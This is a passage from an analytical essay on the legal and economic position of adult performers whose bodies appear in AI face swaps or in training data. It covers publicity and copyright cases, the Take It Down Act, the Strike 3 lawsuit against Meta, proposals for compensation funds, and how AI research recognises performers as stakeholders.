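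These cases offer little help with a body generated by a general image model. Cohen and Motschenbacher were in the photographs, whereas a generated body may resemble a performer without being a picture of her. A personalised model, however, is made to produce a recognisable likeness, so someone who sells its output is using that likeness to make money.

### When copyright overrides the claim

Even a recognisable performer can lose a likeness claim, because federal copyright law overrides, or preempts, state-law claims that amount to copyright claims. This makes sense, because if everyone in a film could use state law to block its sale, a distributor would need permission from each of them, and the copyright would be worth much less.

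In *Maloney*, two former college basketball players sued a company that sold downloads of photographs of their championship win, typically for $20 to $30 each. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them. It held that a person can sue over the use of her likeness on merchandise or in advertising, but that copyright law overrides her claim if the likeness is part of a copyrighted artistic work that the defendant is distributing for personal use. The players were objecting to the sale of the photographs themselves, which was for the copyright owner to decide.

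The court relied partly on its own 2010 decision in *Jules Jordan Video*. An adult film actor who owned the copyright in his films had sued a company for selling counterfeit DVDs of them, and claimed that it had also misappropriated his name and persona. The court held that copyright law overrode the persona claim. This applied even to the pictures on the DVD covers, because they were stills from the films.

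These rulings are a serious obstacle for a performer whose face has been replaced in a face swap. Her body appears only in the copied recording, and copyright already covers altered versions of a recording. A court could therefore tell her to rely on copyright, but a studio often owns it.

*KNB* is more favourable to performers. A company owned 417 erotic photographs showing 452 models, none of them famous, who had transferred their publicity rights to the company. It sued a website that had copied the photographs and charged members to see them. According to the complaint, the models were valuable partly because they were unknown, since adult sites look for new faces. The California Court of Appeal allowed the claims. In its view, copyright overrides a model's claim when she tries to stop the copyright owner from publishing the pictures, but not when the defendant had no right to publish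 them.

That reasoning would help a performer against a pirate, but it is hard to reconcile with *Jules Jordan*, where the sellers were also pirates. The Ninth Circuit has explained *KNB* as a case about advertising, because the website used some of the photographs to attract customers. A performer might therefore do better in a California state court than in a federal one.

*KNB* also recounts a 1959 New York case about what a release covers. The model Mary Jane Russell had signed an unrestricted release for a bookstore's advertisement. A bedsheet manufacturer bought the negative and altered the picture so that she appeared to be a call girl waiting for a client. The court held that her release did not automatically cover every kind of altered picture. A recognisable performer could likewise argue that a release does not automatically cover a face swap.

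The plaintiff in the Ninth Circuit case *Young v. NeoCortext, Inc* (2024) was the person whose face had been replaced. A phone app let users replace celebrities' faces with their own in film and television clips, some of which showed Kyland Young. The free versions carried the app's watermark, which users could pay to remove, so Young argued that these clips advertised the paid version. The court let the claim proceed, but its ruling does not bind later courts.

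A performer could use Young's argument against a site that gives away face swaps to sell subscriptions. But in Young's case, users could search the app's clips by name, which suggested that the company knew it was using him. A site selling sexual face swaps advertises the celebrity's name and may not know the performer's name.

California also has a defence for works that transform a likeness into something new. It depends on whether the likeness is mere raw material or the "very sum and substance" of the work. The court refused this defence at such an early stage, partly because the clips allegedly showed Young in the roles that had made him known. The maker of a sexual face swap could argue that an unknown performer's body was only raw material for a picture of someone else, which is close to the treatment performers object to.

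A more recent ruling makes it harder to rely on the exception for advertising. Delacruz, a professional model, posed for a swimwear campaign. She said she had agreed to the use of her picture only on social media, but the company put it on billboards. In July 2026 a federal court in California held that copyright law overrode her claim because she had posed for advertisements. Tushnet (2026), in *court finds ROP claim preempted where model initially consented*, doubts that result. The ruling could matter in the sex industry. A Las Vegas lawyer quoted by Salon says strip clubs often use workers' promotional photographs on websites or billboards without permission.

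The court also drew on another appeals court's test of whether the defendant extracted the person's likeness so that it appears independently of the original work. A face swap leaves the performer's body in its original scene, whereas a personalised model can put her likeness into any scene. Under this test, someone who copies footage of her may be safer from a likeness claim than someone who imitates her without copying any footage.

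Training a model on her film probably doesn't give her a publicity claim by itself. A developer that copies the film into a dataset isn't using her identity to sell anything, unless it advertises with her name or promotes the model's ability to reproduce her.

### The Take It Down Act

Intimate-image laws can apply even when nobody is making money. The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to publish certain real or fake intimate images of adults. It also requires websites to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act protects an "identifiable individual", meaning someone who appears in the image at least in part and whose "face, likeness, or other distinguishing characteristic", such as a unique birthmark, is displayed.

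A performer with a recognisable tattoo could therefore qualify in a face swap, while one without marks probably could not. But the criminal offences do not apply if the performer "voluntarily exposed" what the image depicts in "a public or commercial setting". She could argue that she exposed her body in the original scene, not the altered one. A defendant would answer that the altered scene shows nothing of her that she had not already exposed commercially in the original. The defendant's reading seems closer to the Act's wording.

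The condition is less of a problem when a fake shows something new. Octavia Red doesn't perform anal scenes, so a fake one would show something she has never exposed. Publishing a realistic fake of this kind without her consent could be a crime if the publisher meant to harm her or did harm her, including financially.

The removal rules don't repeat the condition about commercial settings. They cover an intimate image that shows an identifiable person and was published without her consent. A recognisable performer can therefore probably have a face swap removed even if its publisher committed no crime. The website must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The request needs a signature and contact details, but a performer who hides her legal name can authorise someone else to make it.

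The Act says nothing about training, because its offences and its removal duty both concern publication.

### Removing too much

The removal duty could also harm performers if, as Farid warned, people report lawful pornography as abuse. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told MIT Technology Review that the Act "allows for the coordinated effort to scrub adult content from the internet". He pointed to Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's policy plan, which aims to rid the web of pornography.

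Websites have an incentive to remove too much. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can take action against a site that ignores a valid request, whereas the Act protects a site from lawsuits if it removes a lawful image in good faith. The 48-hour deadline also leaves little time to find a performer's release. The Act gives uploaders no procedure for contesting a removal. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that NCII is a serious and gendered harm but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship".

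Supporters say the Act is narrow. Bond (2025), in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, a memo to members of the House of Representatives, calls it a constitutional and targeted response to a dire need. The text partly supports this. A complainant must sign the removal request, identify the image and state a good-faith belief that it is not consensual. A site is protected from lawsuits over a removal only if the facts or circumstances make the unlawful publication apparent, so a site that deleted a studio's whole catalogue after one vague complaint might not be covered. However, a performer may have little to sue over anyway, because websites' terms usually let the sites remove what they like.

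Websites had to have a removal process by 19 May 2026. The next day Newsroom America reported that the FTC had sent warning letters to a dozen sites. In September the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained what to do if a platform had missed the deadline. Both measures target sites that remove too little, so they neither support nor undercut Goldman's warning. Better evidence would be the number of requests sites rejected as false and the number of lawful videos they removed and later restored.

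### Privacy, distress and defamation

Older kinds of claim also depend on whether the person can be recognised. Goldman told MIT Technology Review that victims can sue for invasion of privacy. But US law doesn't really treat the image as an invasion if the body has no unique markers, "because we don't know who to attribute it to".

In a 2018 study of court decisions about non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), Goldman found that some plaintiffs had won by claiming intentional infliction of emotional distress. This claim too requires the plaintiff to be clearly identifiable, and it may require proof that the defendant intended to harm her in particular. Someone who makes a face swap to humiliate a celebrity may never have thought about the performer whose body he used. He could therefore argue that he didn't intend to harm her, even though his indifference is part of her complaint.

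George (2024), in *Defamation in the time of Deepfakes*, argues that defamation is the best claim for a woman whose face appears in a deepfake. A realistic fake amounts to a false statement about her sex life, and it can damage her reputation even if viewers know it is synthetic. This argument doesn't help the performer in a face swap, because she did perform the scene. It would better suit someone like Red if a fake showed her doing something she has always refused to do.

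George also explains that revenge-porn laws don't protect women whose faces appear in deepfakes, because the images do not expose their real bodies. A face swap does expose the performer's real body, but viewers may not know whose it is. If a law requires the victim to be recognisable and her real body to be exposed, the maker may escape it because neither woman meets both conditions.

### Newer laws and proposals

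Most newer proposals protect recognisable people from fakes or ban the tools used to make fakes. According to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*, the Senate Judiciary Committee has approved a bill that would let people report AI deepfakes for removal. A few senators had free-speech concerns but thought they could resolve them before a full vote.

The 2025 versions of two US federal bills, the DEFIANCE Act and the NO FAKES Act, would let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves and create a national right over digital replicas, respectively. That year, Denmark's government proposed giving people rights over realistic imitations of their body, face and voice. Several governments have also moved to ban nudification apps.

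| Measure | Would it help the performer in a face swap? | Does it cover training? |
|---|---|---|
| DEFIANCE Act, 2025 version | Only if she is identifiable | No |
| NO FAKES Act, 2025 version | Only if she is readily identifiable | No |
| Danish proposal, 2025 | Doubtful, because a face swap copies her body instead of imitating it | No |
| Bans on nudification apps | No, they protect the person in the clothed photograph | Only indirectly |

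The EU has approved a ban on these apps, and the UK and Australian governments have said they will ban or restrict them, according to MIT Technology Review. Minnesota has passed its own ban, which xAI sued to block in July 2026. Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, condemns the apps but considers Minnesota's law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. Bans are also hard to enforce. Craanen, the researcher on gender-based violence, notes that these services often reappear under new names after app stores remove them. A ban doesn't give the people whose pictures trained an app any claim, but it removes one reason for collecting those pictures.

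In *Do deepfakes, digital replicas and human digital twins justify personality rights?*, Bosher (2026) proposes a broader personality right for the UK. Victims there currently rely on a patchwork of intellectual property, defamation and criminal law, along with passing off, a claim against people who trade on someone else's reputation. Under the proposal, everyone would automatically have a personality right. They could not waive it, and it would last until 70 years after their death. Exceptions would protect free expression.

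For performers, the ban on waivers could matter most. It would stop studios from using a broad release to make performers give up the right altogether, which would answer part of O'Bryan's objection to permanent contracts. But performers who license digital doubles of themselves would still need to be able to permit particular uses, or they would lose income. The right's long duration could also be a problem if, after a performer died, it gave control of her image to relatives who had despised her work.

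Bosher's description of deepfakes includes swapping someone's body as well as their face or voice, so a personality right might in principle protect a body. A court would still need a way to decide whose body it was. The proposed right is aimed at unauthorised replicas, but one harm Bosher describes, the loss of creative work to AI, does not require a replica. A generated performer who looks like nobody in particular could take a real performer's customers without infringing anyone's personality right.

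## Who owns the recorded performance, and what is owed for the work?

A performer nobody can recognise gets little help from privacy or publicity law. Copyright protects the recording, so its owner can object to a copied scene no matter whose face is on it, but that owner is usually the studio rather than the performer.

### Why actors rarely own their scenes

Cindy Lee Garcia earned $500 for a part in the low-budget film *Desert Warrior*, according to JD Supra. The film never appeared. The producer dubbed over her lines and used five seconds of her performance in an anti-Islamic video, and she received death threats. Garcia asked a court to make Google remove the video from YouTube, arguing that she held a copyright in her performance. On appeal in 2014, two of three Ninth Circuit judges agreed with her, but a larger panel of the court overturned their decision in *Garcia v. Google* (2015).

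The court's first reason was that copyright protects a work once its author has recorded it or authorised the recording. Garcia performed, but the film-makers recorded her. Art Law Report (2015) gives the example of a dancer in Central Park, who can't claim copyright in her dance alone but can if she videotapes herself. The court also treated a film as one integrated work. Tushnet (2015) explains in *Garcia v. Google reversed, many sigh in relief* that the judges deferred to the Copyright Office, which has long refused to register an individual actor's performance within a film. They feared that separate copyrights for every actor would "make Swiss Cheese of copyright" (quoted in Locke Lord, 2015).

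Alex Kozinski, who had written the 2014 decision, dissented in *Cindy Garcia v. Google, Inc*. He argued that the performance was original and became fixed the moment somebody recorded it, so the majority was robbing performers of rights that Congress had given them. The law firm Fross Zelnick notes that the court stopped short of ruling that no actor can ever hold a copyright interest in a film. An adult performer who is on screen for a whole scene contributes far more than Garcia did and could try to claim such an interest. Her chances look poor, since Obradovich reports that a second appeals court soon followed *Garcia* and refused even a director a separate copyright. A standard release would also probably have transferred any rights the performer had.

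Tushnet points out that Garcia might still have had publicity, defamation or contract claims. But copyright law can override a publicity claim, as it did for the basketball players in *Maloney*.

Independent creators are better placed, because someone who films herself generally owns the result, though she may need a written agreement if a friend operated the camera or another performer helped to make the scene. She also has to register the work before she can sue in the United States. She can claim statutory damages, the fixed sums that courts award without proof of loss, only if she registered the work before the copying began or within three months of publication. A studio with lawyers registers its work routinely, but a creator who posts a new clip every day may not.

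### What the Beijing Treaty would give them

Not all other countries share the American view that a film actor has no rights of her own to protect. WIPO's *Beijing Treaty on Audiovisual Performances* (2012) gives screen performers rights separate from the film's copyright. Von Lewinski (2020), in *The Beijing Treaty on Audiovisual Performances*, calls it the first international treaty to protect them comprehensively, since earlier agreements had largely left them out. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Beijing Treaty on Audiovisual Performances*, the treaty gives performers exclusive rights to authorise the copying, distribution, rental and online release of their recorded performances.

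Article 12 lets a country provide that those rights pass to the producer once the performer agrees to the recording, unless her contract says otherwise. The Senate document explains that this compromise protects "work made for hire", the American rule that gives an employer the copyright in some commissioned work. WIPO's *Summary of the Beijing Treaty on Audiovisual Performances (2012)* adds that a country can still entitle the performer to royalties or "equitable remuneration" after the transfer. Such a country could require a payment to performers whenever a studio licensed their films for AI training, without letting any individual performer block the licence.

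The treaty also covers moral rights, which EIFL's *The Beijing Treaty on Audiovisual Performances* lists as attribution, the right to have one's name on the performance, and integrity, the right to object to damaging alterations. Performers keep these rights even after transferring the economic ones. Both rights fit a face swap well, since the maker removes the performer's identity and changes what she did. A defendant could reply that the alteration can't damage her reputation if nobody knows it is her. She would also have to sue under a national law that put the treaty into effect.

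### Takedowns, and what they miss

For most performers, copyright is more useful for getting copies removed than for suing. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law from 1998, the copyright owner can send a website a notice identifying the copy. A site that removes it promptly avoids liability for damages. The uploader can dispute the notice, and the site then normally restores the copy unless the owner sues.

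Unlike the Take It Down Act, this procedure doesn't require the person to be recognisable. An independent creator can have a face swap of her video removed even if its maker has erased every mark on her body. A studio performer usually has to persuade the studio to send the notice, and the studio may have closed or lost interest. The 2014 decision in *Garcia* would have let actors send notices themselves, but it was reversed.

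Takedown Piracy uses video fingerprinting to find copies automatically for studios and creators, but pirates can still move faster than the people removing their copies. In XBIZ's *Porn Piracy* (2026), Jason Tucker of the anti-piracy company Battleship Stance describes shutting down a network of 13 websites. Fifteen more appeared, and when his company removed those, another three went up. The operator eventually agreed to terms. Reba Rocket of Takedown Piracy says AI tools now let pirates change hair colour, clothing, backgrounds and bodies with almost no effort. Each change can make a copy harder to match. Rocket and Tucker sell protection against piracy, so they have a reason to stress the danger, but the tools they describe do exist.

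Better matching wouldn't help against a personalised model, because the model need not copy any frame and copyright does not protect a performer's appearance. A takedown removes a video from a website but not the copy a developer has already downloaded. The owner has to find out about the download before challenging the developer, which is why a case brought by a company that monitors piracy professionally has attracted so much attention.

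### The case against Meta

Strike 3 Holdings and Counterlife Media, which own adult films, sued Meta in a federal court in California in July 2025. They alleged that Meta had downloaded thousands of their films through BitTorrent and used them to train AI. BitTorrent is a file-sharing system whose users download pieces of a file from one another and upload pieces in return.

The companies became suspicious that January, when they learned from the authors' lawsuit *Kadrey v. Meta* that Meta had downloaded pirated books in this way to train its language models. They searched their own records of piracy and, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* (2026), found 47 internet addresses belonging to Meta, which someone had used to download their films 157 times between 2018 and 2025. Adding other addresses with matching download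 patterns brought the total to 2,396 films and 6,008 downloads. The complaint called these other addresses a "stealth network", as Belanger (2025) reports in *Meta denies torrenting porn to train AI*.

TorrentFreak's *Tit-For-Tat* reports that the companies also accused Meta of sharing their films to speed up its downloads of other material. BitTorrent gives faster downloads to people who upload, and someone kept sharing 1,335 of the films for at least three days after the download finished.

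The complaint said an AI company would want pornography because the films offered "a distinct visual model of human form, motion, and interaction", along with unusual dialogue and sounds. The studios, rather than the performers, were making this claim about what performers' bodies contribute to a model.

In October 2025, Meta denied all the allegations and asked the court to dismiss the case. PC Gamer quotes its argument that the downloads, which averaged about 22 a year on a network used by employees, contractors and visitors, were "plainly indicative of private personal use". TechSpot reports that the downloads began in 2018, about four years before Meta says it started the relevant AI research, and that Meta's terms forbid using its models to generate adult content.

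Twenty-two downloads a year is a fair figure for the 157 from Meta's own addresses, but it leaves out the other 97% of the alleged downloads, which came from addresses that Meta says it doesn't control. Most of the case therefore depends on whether the studios can link those addresses to Meta.

### The June 2026 ruling

On 11 June 2026 Judge Eumi Lee let the whole case proceed. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they make a plausible claim, so Lee has not found that Meta did what they allege.

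Meta argued that the studios needed to identify the AI models Meta had trained on their films. Lee disagreed, because downloading and uploading the films without permission would infringe copyright whatever happened to them afterwards.

Lee also found the personal-use explanation hard to believe on the facts alleged. On one day, several of the addresses downloaded pornography, cartoons and television programmes that had nothing in common except a word in their file names. On other days, the addresses switched simultaneously to files with Russian or Chinese names, or downloaded episodes of a television comedy out of order. Lee thought this suggested software searching for keywords. The list of files that showed these patterns did not include the studios' own films. Lee wondered why, but decided that the list still plausibly showed coordination.

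Meta's terms of service didn't persuade the judge either, who observed that they govern what users may do and don't show what data went into the models. More generally, a company's ban on sexual output doesn't show that it kept sexual films out of its training data.

The studios also claimed that Meta was liable for its employees' piracy because it stood to profit. Lee found this plausible, reasoning that more and better training data could attract users to Meta's products. The money Meta had saved by not buying licences would not have been enough to support the claim.

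### What came out afterwards

In July the studios raised the number of films to 2,973, as McGrady (2026) reports in *Meta Platforms Shifts Blame to 'Data Engineer' in VMG Lawsuit*. They had linked 97 of the films to a home internet connection. In its reply, Meta confirmed that the subscriber's adult son had worked for it as a contractor and later as a data engineer, according to TorrentFreak's *Meta Confirms 'Data Engineer' is Behind Key IP Address*. Meta denied that any employee's use of BitTorrent was related to its AI research. It admitted downloading text datasets through BitTorrent to train language models, but said they contained no adult films.

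In late August the studios tried to add a second household. Van der Sar, in *Adult Film Producer Unmasks Prolific 'John Doe' Torrent Pirate as Meta Executive*, describes their claim that an executive at Reality Labs, Meta's virtual reality division, had downloaded nearly 20,000 files at home. The first recorded download of a Strike 3 film there came hours after Strike 3's lawyer sent Meta evidence of piracy, and the studios thought this might mean that Meta had moved the activity out of sight. Meta answered that nothing tied the downloads to the company. It also said the new theory contradicted the studios' earlier one, in which downloads from hidden addresses had started in 2018 and downloads from Meta's own addresses had continued after the warning.

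Lee refused to link the two cases for now. After learning the man's name in October, Meta said he had left before the alleged downloads. The studios say they have traced his piracy to several years before he left.

Meta's own investigation found five employees who appeared to have viewed or opened the studios' films, and then others whom Meta had not yet named, according to a status report that both sides filed on 21 October (Van der Sar, *Meta Employees 'Interacted' With Pirated Copies of Adult Films, Filing Shows*). Meta said it had found no evidence that any of them had torrented the films, and that none of this activity was authorised or related to AI training.

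This fits Meta's original explanation at least as well as it fits the studios', because people who watch pornography at work do open the files. Meta also said its corporate addresses mostly belonged to a public internet service it had bought and then phased out in 2019. That could explain the older downloads, but not the suspicious patterns Lee described, which include downloads from Meta's own addresses in 2022 and 2023.

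So far the studios have better evidence of piracy than of training. Lee treated the downloading as the infringement, so the studios could win at the trial, set for February 2028, even if no one finds out whether a model was trained on any scene.

### Who would be paid if the studios won?

US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each wilfully copied work, so damages for 2,973 films could reach about $446 million. At the ordinary minimum of $750 per film, they would total about $2.2 million.

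The money would go to the copyright owners. Copyright law would not require them to share it with the people in the films, who would be paid only if their contracts entitled them to a share or the studios chose to give them one. An independent creator who had registered her own videos could sue and keep the proceeds, but few creators have software that can record thousands of downloads and match them to a company's network.

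According to a column in the Miami Herald, Strike 3 has filed more than 21,000 lawsuits and settled most of them within months, and one federal judge called it a "copyright troll" that treated his court as a cash machine. This record suggests that settlements are a regular part of the company's business, though it has no bearing on whether Meta copied the films. Nothing in the case so far treats performers as entitled to a share of a settlement.

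A victory could still help performers indirectly. If developers had to buy licences, performers could ask for a share when they negotiated new contracts. Performers who had already signed releases would have less to bargain with, and a studio might sell their scenes to a developer that would otherwise have avoided pornography.

### Is training fair use?

If the studios proved that Meta had trained on their films, Meta could argue fair use, the exception that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider factors including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. Meta has reserved this defence but has not yet relied on it.

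US courts haven't settled whether companies may copy protected work to train AI without permission. Two judges in California ruled for AI companies in June 2025, although one said such copying would often be illegal. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used case summaries from the legal service Westlaw to train a rival search tool. According to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), the court distinguished that tool from generative AI.

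The *ROSS* ruling is most useful to a studio whose films were used to train a direct competitor, such as a pornography generator marketed to the same customers. It is less useful against a general image model that blocks sexual output, because such a model mostly doesn't compete for those customers.

Courts may also have to decide how much piracy matters. In *Kadrey*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that fair use was too important for the judge to let Meta's alleged use of BitTorrent decide the question, according to Bloomberg Law's *Digital Rights Nonprofit Defends Meta's Pirated Books Use for AI* (2025). This is a reasonable point for performers, whose objection to training would be the same if Meta had bought every film.

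### Treating data as labour

Copyright rewards whoever owns the recording, whereas Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) focus on the people who produce data. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, they argue that technology companies treat data as capital, a by-product of people's activity that a company may collect and keep. If we treated it as labour instead, the people who produced it would expect to be paid and would have a reason to supply more and better data. One person has no power to demand payment from a company that dominates the market, so Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues look to competition, government and unions of data workers.

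They were thinking mainly of people who use online services, many of whom would not consider posting holiday photographs a job. The argument applies more easily to performers. The scholar Heather Berg writes that "every porn scene is a record of people at work", a line that Easterbrook-Smith quotes in a 2025 article on AI and pornography. A performer prepared for the scene, held uncomfortable positions under hot lights and did it for money.

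One objection is that the performer has already been paid for that work. A bricklayer doesn't collect rent from the house, and a performer who took a flat fee sold any claim to the film's later earnings along with her day's labour. Employers commonly own what their staff make, and most of us don't think this is unfair.

The objection that performers have already sold their work is strongest when a developer licensed the film from a studio whose release clearly covered AI training. It doesn't justify the actions of a developer that took the film from a pirate site and paid neither the studio nor the performer. It also assumes that selling work once is the natural arrangement, yet Hollywood actors receive residuals, payments for the later reuse of their performances, which their union won by bargaining. Adult performers' lack of residuals may reflect their bargaining power more than what they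 deserve.

The other objection is that each person's contribution is tiny. The experiments on removing training pictures suggest that losing one performer may hardly change a model, even though losing all of them may make it much worse. A developer has no reason to pay someone whose pictures it can drop. Workers often face this problem, and the usual remedy is to bargain together.

A performers' union would be in a weaker position than a film actors' union. Developers can find nude pictures elsewhere, including amateur photographs and images from other models, and they may already have copies of everything the union wants to withhold. Collective bargaining would probably need to be backed by a law requiring developers to ask permission or pay.

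Paying for training data is at least practical in other fields. In Senate testimony critical of AI companies, Pritt (2025) describes a "robust and growing licensing market" for it. But a payer has to know whom to pay, and many performers would be reluctant to put their legal names on a register beside their stage names. An independent body could hold the names and pass on the money, as collecting societies do for musicians, if performers trusted it to keep the list safe.

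### Dividing an invented $100 million

Suppose, using invented figures, that developers pay $100 million into a fund for 200 million images of 50,000 performers. The fund could pay 50 cents per image, pay each performer $2,000, or split the money equally between the two methods, so that each performer gets $1,000 plus 25 cents per image.

| Method | Performer with 10,000 images | Performer with 100 images |
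|---|---|---|
| By image | $5,000 | $50 |
| Equal shares | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Half by each method | $3,500 | $1,025 |

The average performer in this example has 4,000 images, so anyone with fewer would do better from equal shares.

If the payment is a wage, it seems fair to pay someone with a ten-year career more than someone who posed once, because they did more work. But paying by image is a poor way to measure that work. A photographer can take hundreds of images in an afternoon, a video contains thousands of nearly identical frames, and pirates copy popular scenes again and again. A fund that counted every file would pay the most to the people pirates had copied most. It would also need a rule for scenes with several performers.

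Equal shares make more sense if the payment is compensation for using someone's body without asking. The woman with 100 images has the same complaint as the woman with 10,000, and she may regret those images more. But equal shares would also give $2,000 to someone who appears in the background of one picture, and would encourage doubtful claims.

For pictures that developers have already used, it seems better to pay an equal share to every performer who appears in at least a modest minimum number of images. The performers were usually paid something for the original work, but they had no chance to refuse training or set a price for it. Under future licences, however, a performer who agrees to supply new material could reasonably expect more for supplying more of it.

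The closest real comparison is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, which received final approval in July 2026. It covered about 480,000 titles and paid roughly $3,000 for each before legal fees, regardless of the book's length or sales. As with paying by image, prolific authors get more, but nobody tried to measure how much any book had improved the model.

The settlement is a less encouraging precedent for performers than its size suggests. Anthropic paid for pirating the books, since the judge had already ruled that training on books was fair use. The settlement covered only registered works. Authors could claim the money, typically shared with a publisher, because they held rights in their books, whereas a studio performer normally holds no rights in the recording.

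At $3,000 a title, Strike 3 and Counterlife's 2,973 films would bring in about $9 million, or 2% of the maximum the studios could claim. If the studios kept half and split the rest between two performers per film, each performer would get $750 a film. No law or agreement requires the studios to share the money.

### Is AI taking performers' income?

Payment for past work matters more if the resulting models reduce demand for new work. Easterbrook-Smith (2025) argues in *Pornographic aura, AI and the value of authenticity* that they probably won't do so on a large scale.

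Easterbrook-Smith begins by asking why people pay for pornography when so much of it is free. Many viewers want authenticity, which can mean that the sex really happened, that the performers enjoyed it, or that a fan feels some connection with the performer. Easterbrook-Smith borrows the idea of "aura" from the critic Walter Benjamin, who used it for the special quality of an original artwork that exists in one place and has a history. A filmed scene can be copied endlessly, but it still records what particular people did on a particular day. Viewers look for signs that the pleasure is real and enjoy making that judgement, but a generated scene gives them nothing to judge because no event took place.

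A performer has time to make only so many scenes and answer so many messages, and that scarcity is part of what subscribers pay for.

Easterbrook-Smith thinks some performers could lose work to AI. Standardised studio scenes, filmed from the usual angles on the usual sets, are the easiest to replace, and direct sales to fans are the hardest. Performers might also sell generated images of themselves, which would keep some connection to a real person.

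This is a theory of what viewers value, and it includes no data on performers' earnings. Easterbrook-Smith cites an experiment by Marini and colleagues (2024), which found that people reported less arousal from images they believed to be AI-generated. Easterbrook-Smith's own account also depends on what the viewer believes, since the viewer stops judging the performer's pleasure once it becomes apparent that the image is generated. If it never becomes apparent, the viewer may enjoy a fake scene as much as a real one. Image and video models have improved since the article appeared in June 2025, so generated scenes now pass as real more easily.

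The article also sets aside chatbots, although private messages are a large part of what many independent creators sell. It notes that the chatbots available at the time wrote unnaturally and invented biographical details. Those were faults of early products, and creators would be unwise to plan their careers on the assumption that they will return.

Reporting from 2026 gives better evidence that creators' income is being diverted than that creators are being replaced. XBIZ describes fake accounts that imitate creators and collect money from their fans, the kind of fraud that Tanya Tate's fans fell for. This partly supports Easterbrook-Smith, since scammers copy real women because fans want a real woman. But it also shows that fans can pay for the connection without getting it, and the theory depends on this being uncommon.

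Performers differ on how much AI threatens their work. Octavia Red fears losing subscribers to deepfakes, while Jennifer doubts that AI will replace her in-person work. Both views fit the idea that the risk depends on what a performer sells.

Income surveys don't yet show whether AI is replacing performers. SWR Data's 2025 survey, in which many creators reported falling incomes, was about age-verification laws, and the sex workers AlgorithmWatch interviewed had lost money because they were afraid to advertise. A performer whose earnings fell over the same period could have lost customers because of age checks, reduced advertising, piracy or AI. Easterbrook-Smith's prediction offers one way to distinguish these causes. If AI is replacing performers, bookings for routine studio scenes should fall sooner and further than sales to regular subscribers, whereas age checks on websites would probably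 reduce both.

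## Who counts as a stakeholder in an image model?

A stakeholder is a person or group with a claim to have their interests weighed in a decision because it affects them or depends on them. Adult performers seem to qualify for both reasons, but early research on training data rarely mentioned them. Most performers can't sue a developer, as studios can, or bargain through a union, as Hollywood actors can, so they depend on the people who build, study or regulate image models to treat them as stakeholders.

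### An omission in the research

In *Sex workers rights and AI* (2023), Eddie Ungless, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, complained that people discussed pornography in scraped datasets as a danger to viewers, which it can be, but rarely considered the rights of those who appear in it. Ungless partly blamed stigma, which makes it easy to ignore what sex workers need. Ungless also blamed researchers' tendency to define harmful content by their own reactions, which means the discussion rarely goes further than "bad (for me to see)". This habit doesn't require prejudice against sex workers, and Ungless thought it also led researchers to neglect other marginalised groups.

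The definition of a stakeholder affects which remedies seem adequate. If the only harm considered is that someone might see pornography by accident, a developer can fix it by blocking sexual output. Blocking does much less for a performer who objects to the use of her pictures in training, because the developer has already used them.

Ungless had seen no discussion of the rights of the person whose body appears in a deepfake. The essay *Body Doubles* had discussed those rights in 2018, but in a magazine that AI researchers may not have read. Among researchers, Prabhu and Birhane were an early exception, though they were concerned with everyone in the pictures. They wanted their field to treat consent as strictly as medicine and anthropology do. They also objected to researchers using Creative Commons licences to get around consent. These licences let others reuse a photographer's work, and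 the photographer can grant one without asking the person in the photograph.

Bird, Ungless and Kasirzadeh (2023), in *Typology of Risks of Generative Text-to-Image Models*, reviewed the literature and identified 22 risks, noting whom each one affects. They took four stakeholder groups from earlier work (developers, users, regulators and people affected by a model's output) and added the people who make training images and the people who appear in them. They call the people in the images "data subjects", using the term more broadly than data protection law does, to include people nobody can identify. They say discussions of explicit content do not adequately consider sex workers.

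Their table covers performers less fully than this suggests. It lists the people in the images under six of the 22 risks, including sexual images, invasion of privacy and copying of a likeness, but not under loss of creative work, which it assigns to image makers and users. AI could replace both an independent creator who films herself and a studio performer, but only the independent creator would count as a maker. The entry for sexual images does include financial loss, but the accompanying text is about people whose likenesses have been manipulated and users who come across pornography by accident. A performer whose body appears under another woman's face doesn't fit either description well.

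### Whom people ask now

Recent research pays more attention to people who never meant to supply training data. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) describes the "reluctant data contributor", who would withdraw from training if she knew about it and could. One interviewee, Maddie, realised that her public research blogs had become training data. Another, Sabrina, did volunteer data work and said that continuing should not count as consent. Interviewees could often refuse only by leaving the platform. Performers are in a similar position, but leaving a platform doesn't remove copies of their films that pirates have already made.

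Researchers who ask workers about generative AI have often chosen people who make things. Kyi and colleagues, for example, asked creative workers about consent, credit and compensation. All three suit an illustrator, but a retired performer might not want credit at all. Jennifer, now a psychotherapist, would hardly benefit if a developer published her stage name in a list of contributors. A policy designed around artists could therefore harm performers even if it covered them.

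An October 2025 entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, covers the collection of nude images that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection examined. It lists minors, victims of child sexual abuse material, people depicted in non-consensual intimate imagery and academic researchers as allegedly harmed. It doesn't list adult performers, although some of the images came from pornography websites. This is understandable because the Centre's report was about children, but it means the entry leaves out people who agreed to publish a picture without agreeing to its use in a dataset.

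Regulators have heard from sex workers mainly because sex workers approached them. The European AI & Society Fund says lawmakers still often overlook sex workers' digital rights when developing AI rules. Companies may be starting to listen. Meta registered for the launch of an ESWA report in 2025, and a month later 44 organisations from the network wrote to Meta's Oversight Board about hidden posts and discriminatory moderation, but not about training data. The training-data summaries that the EU requires show where pictures came from, but not whether the people in them agreed.

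### Four tests

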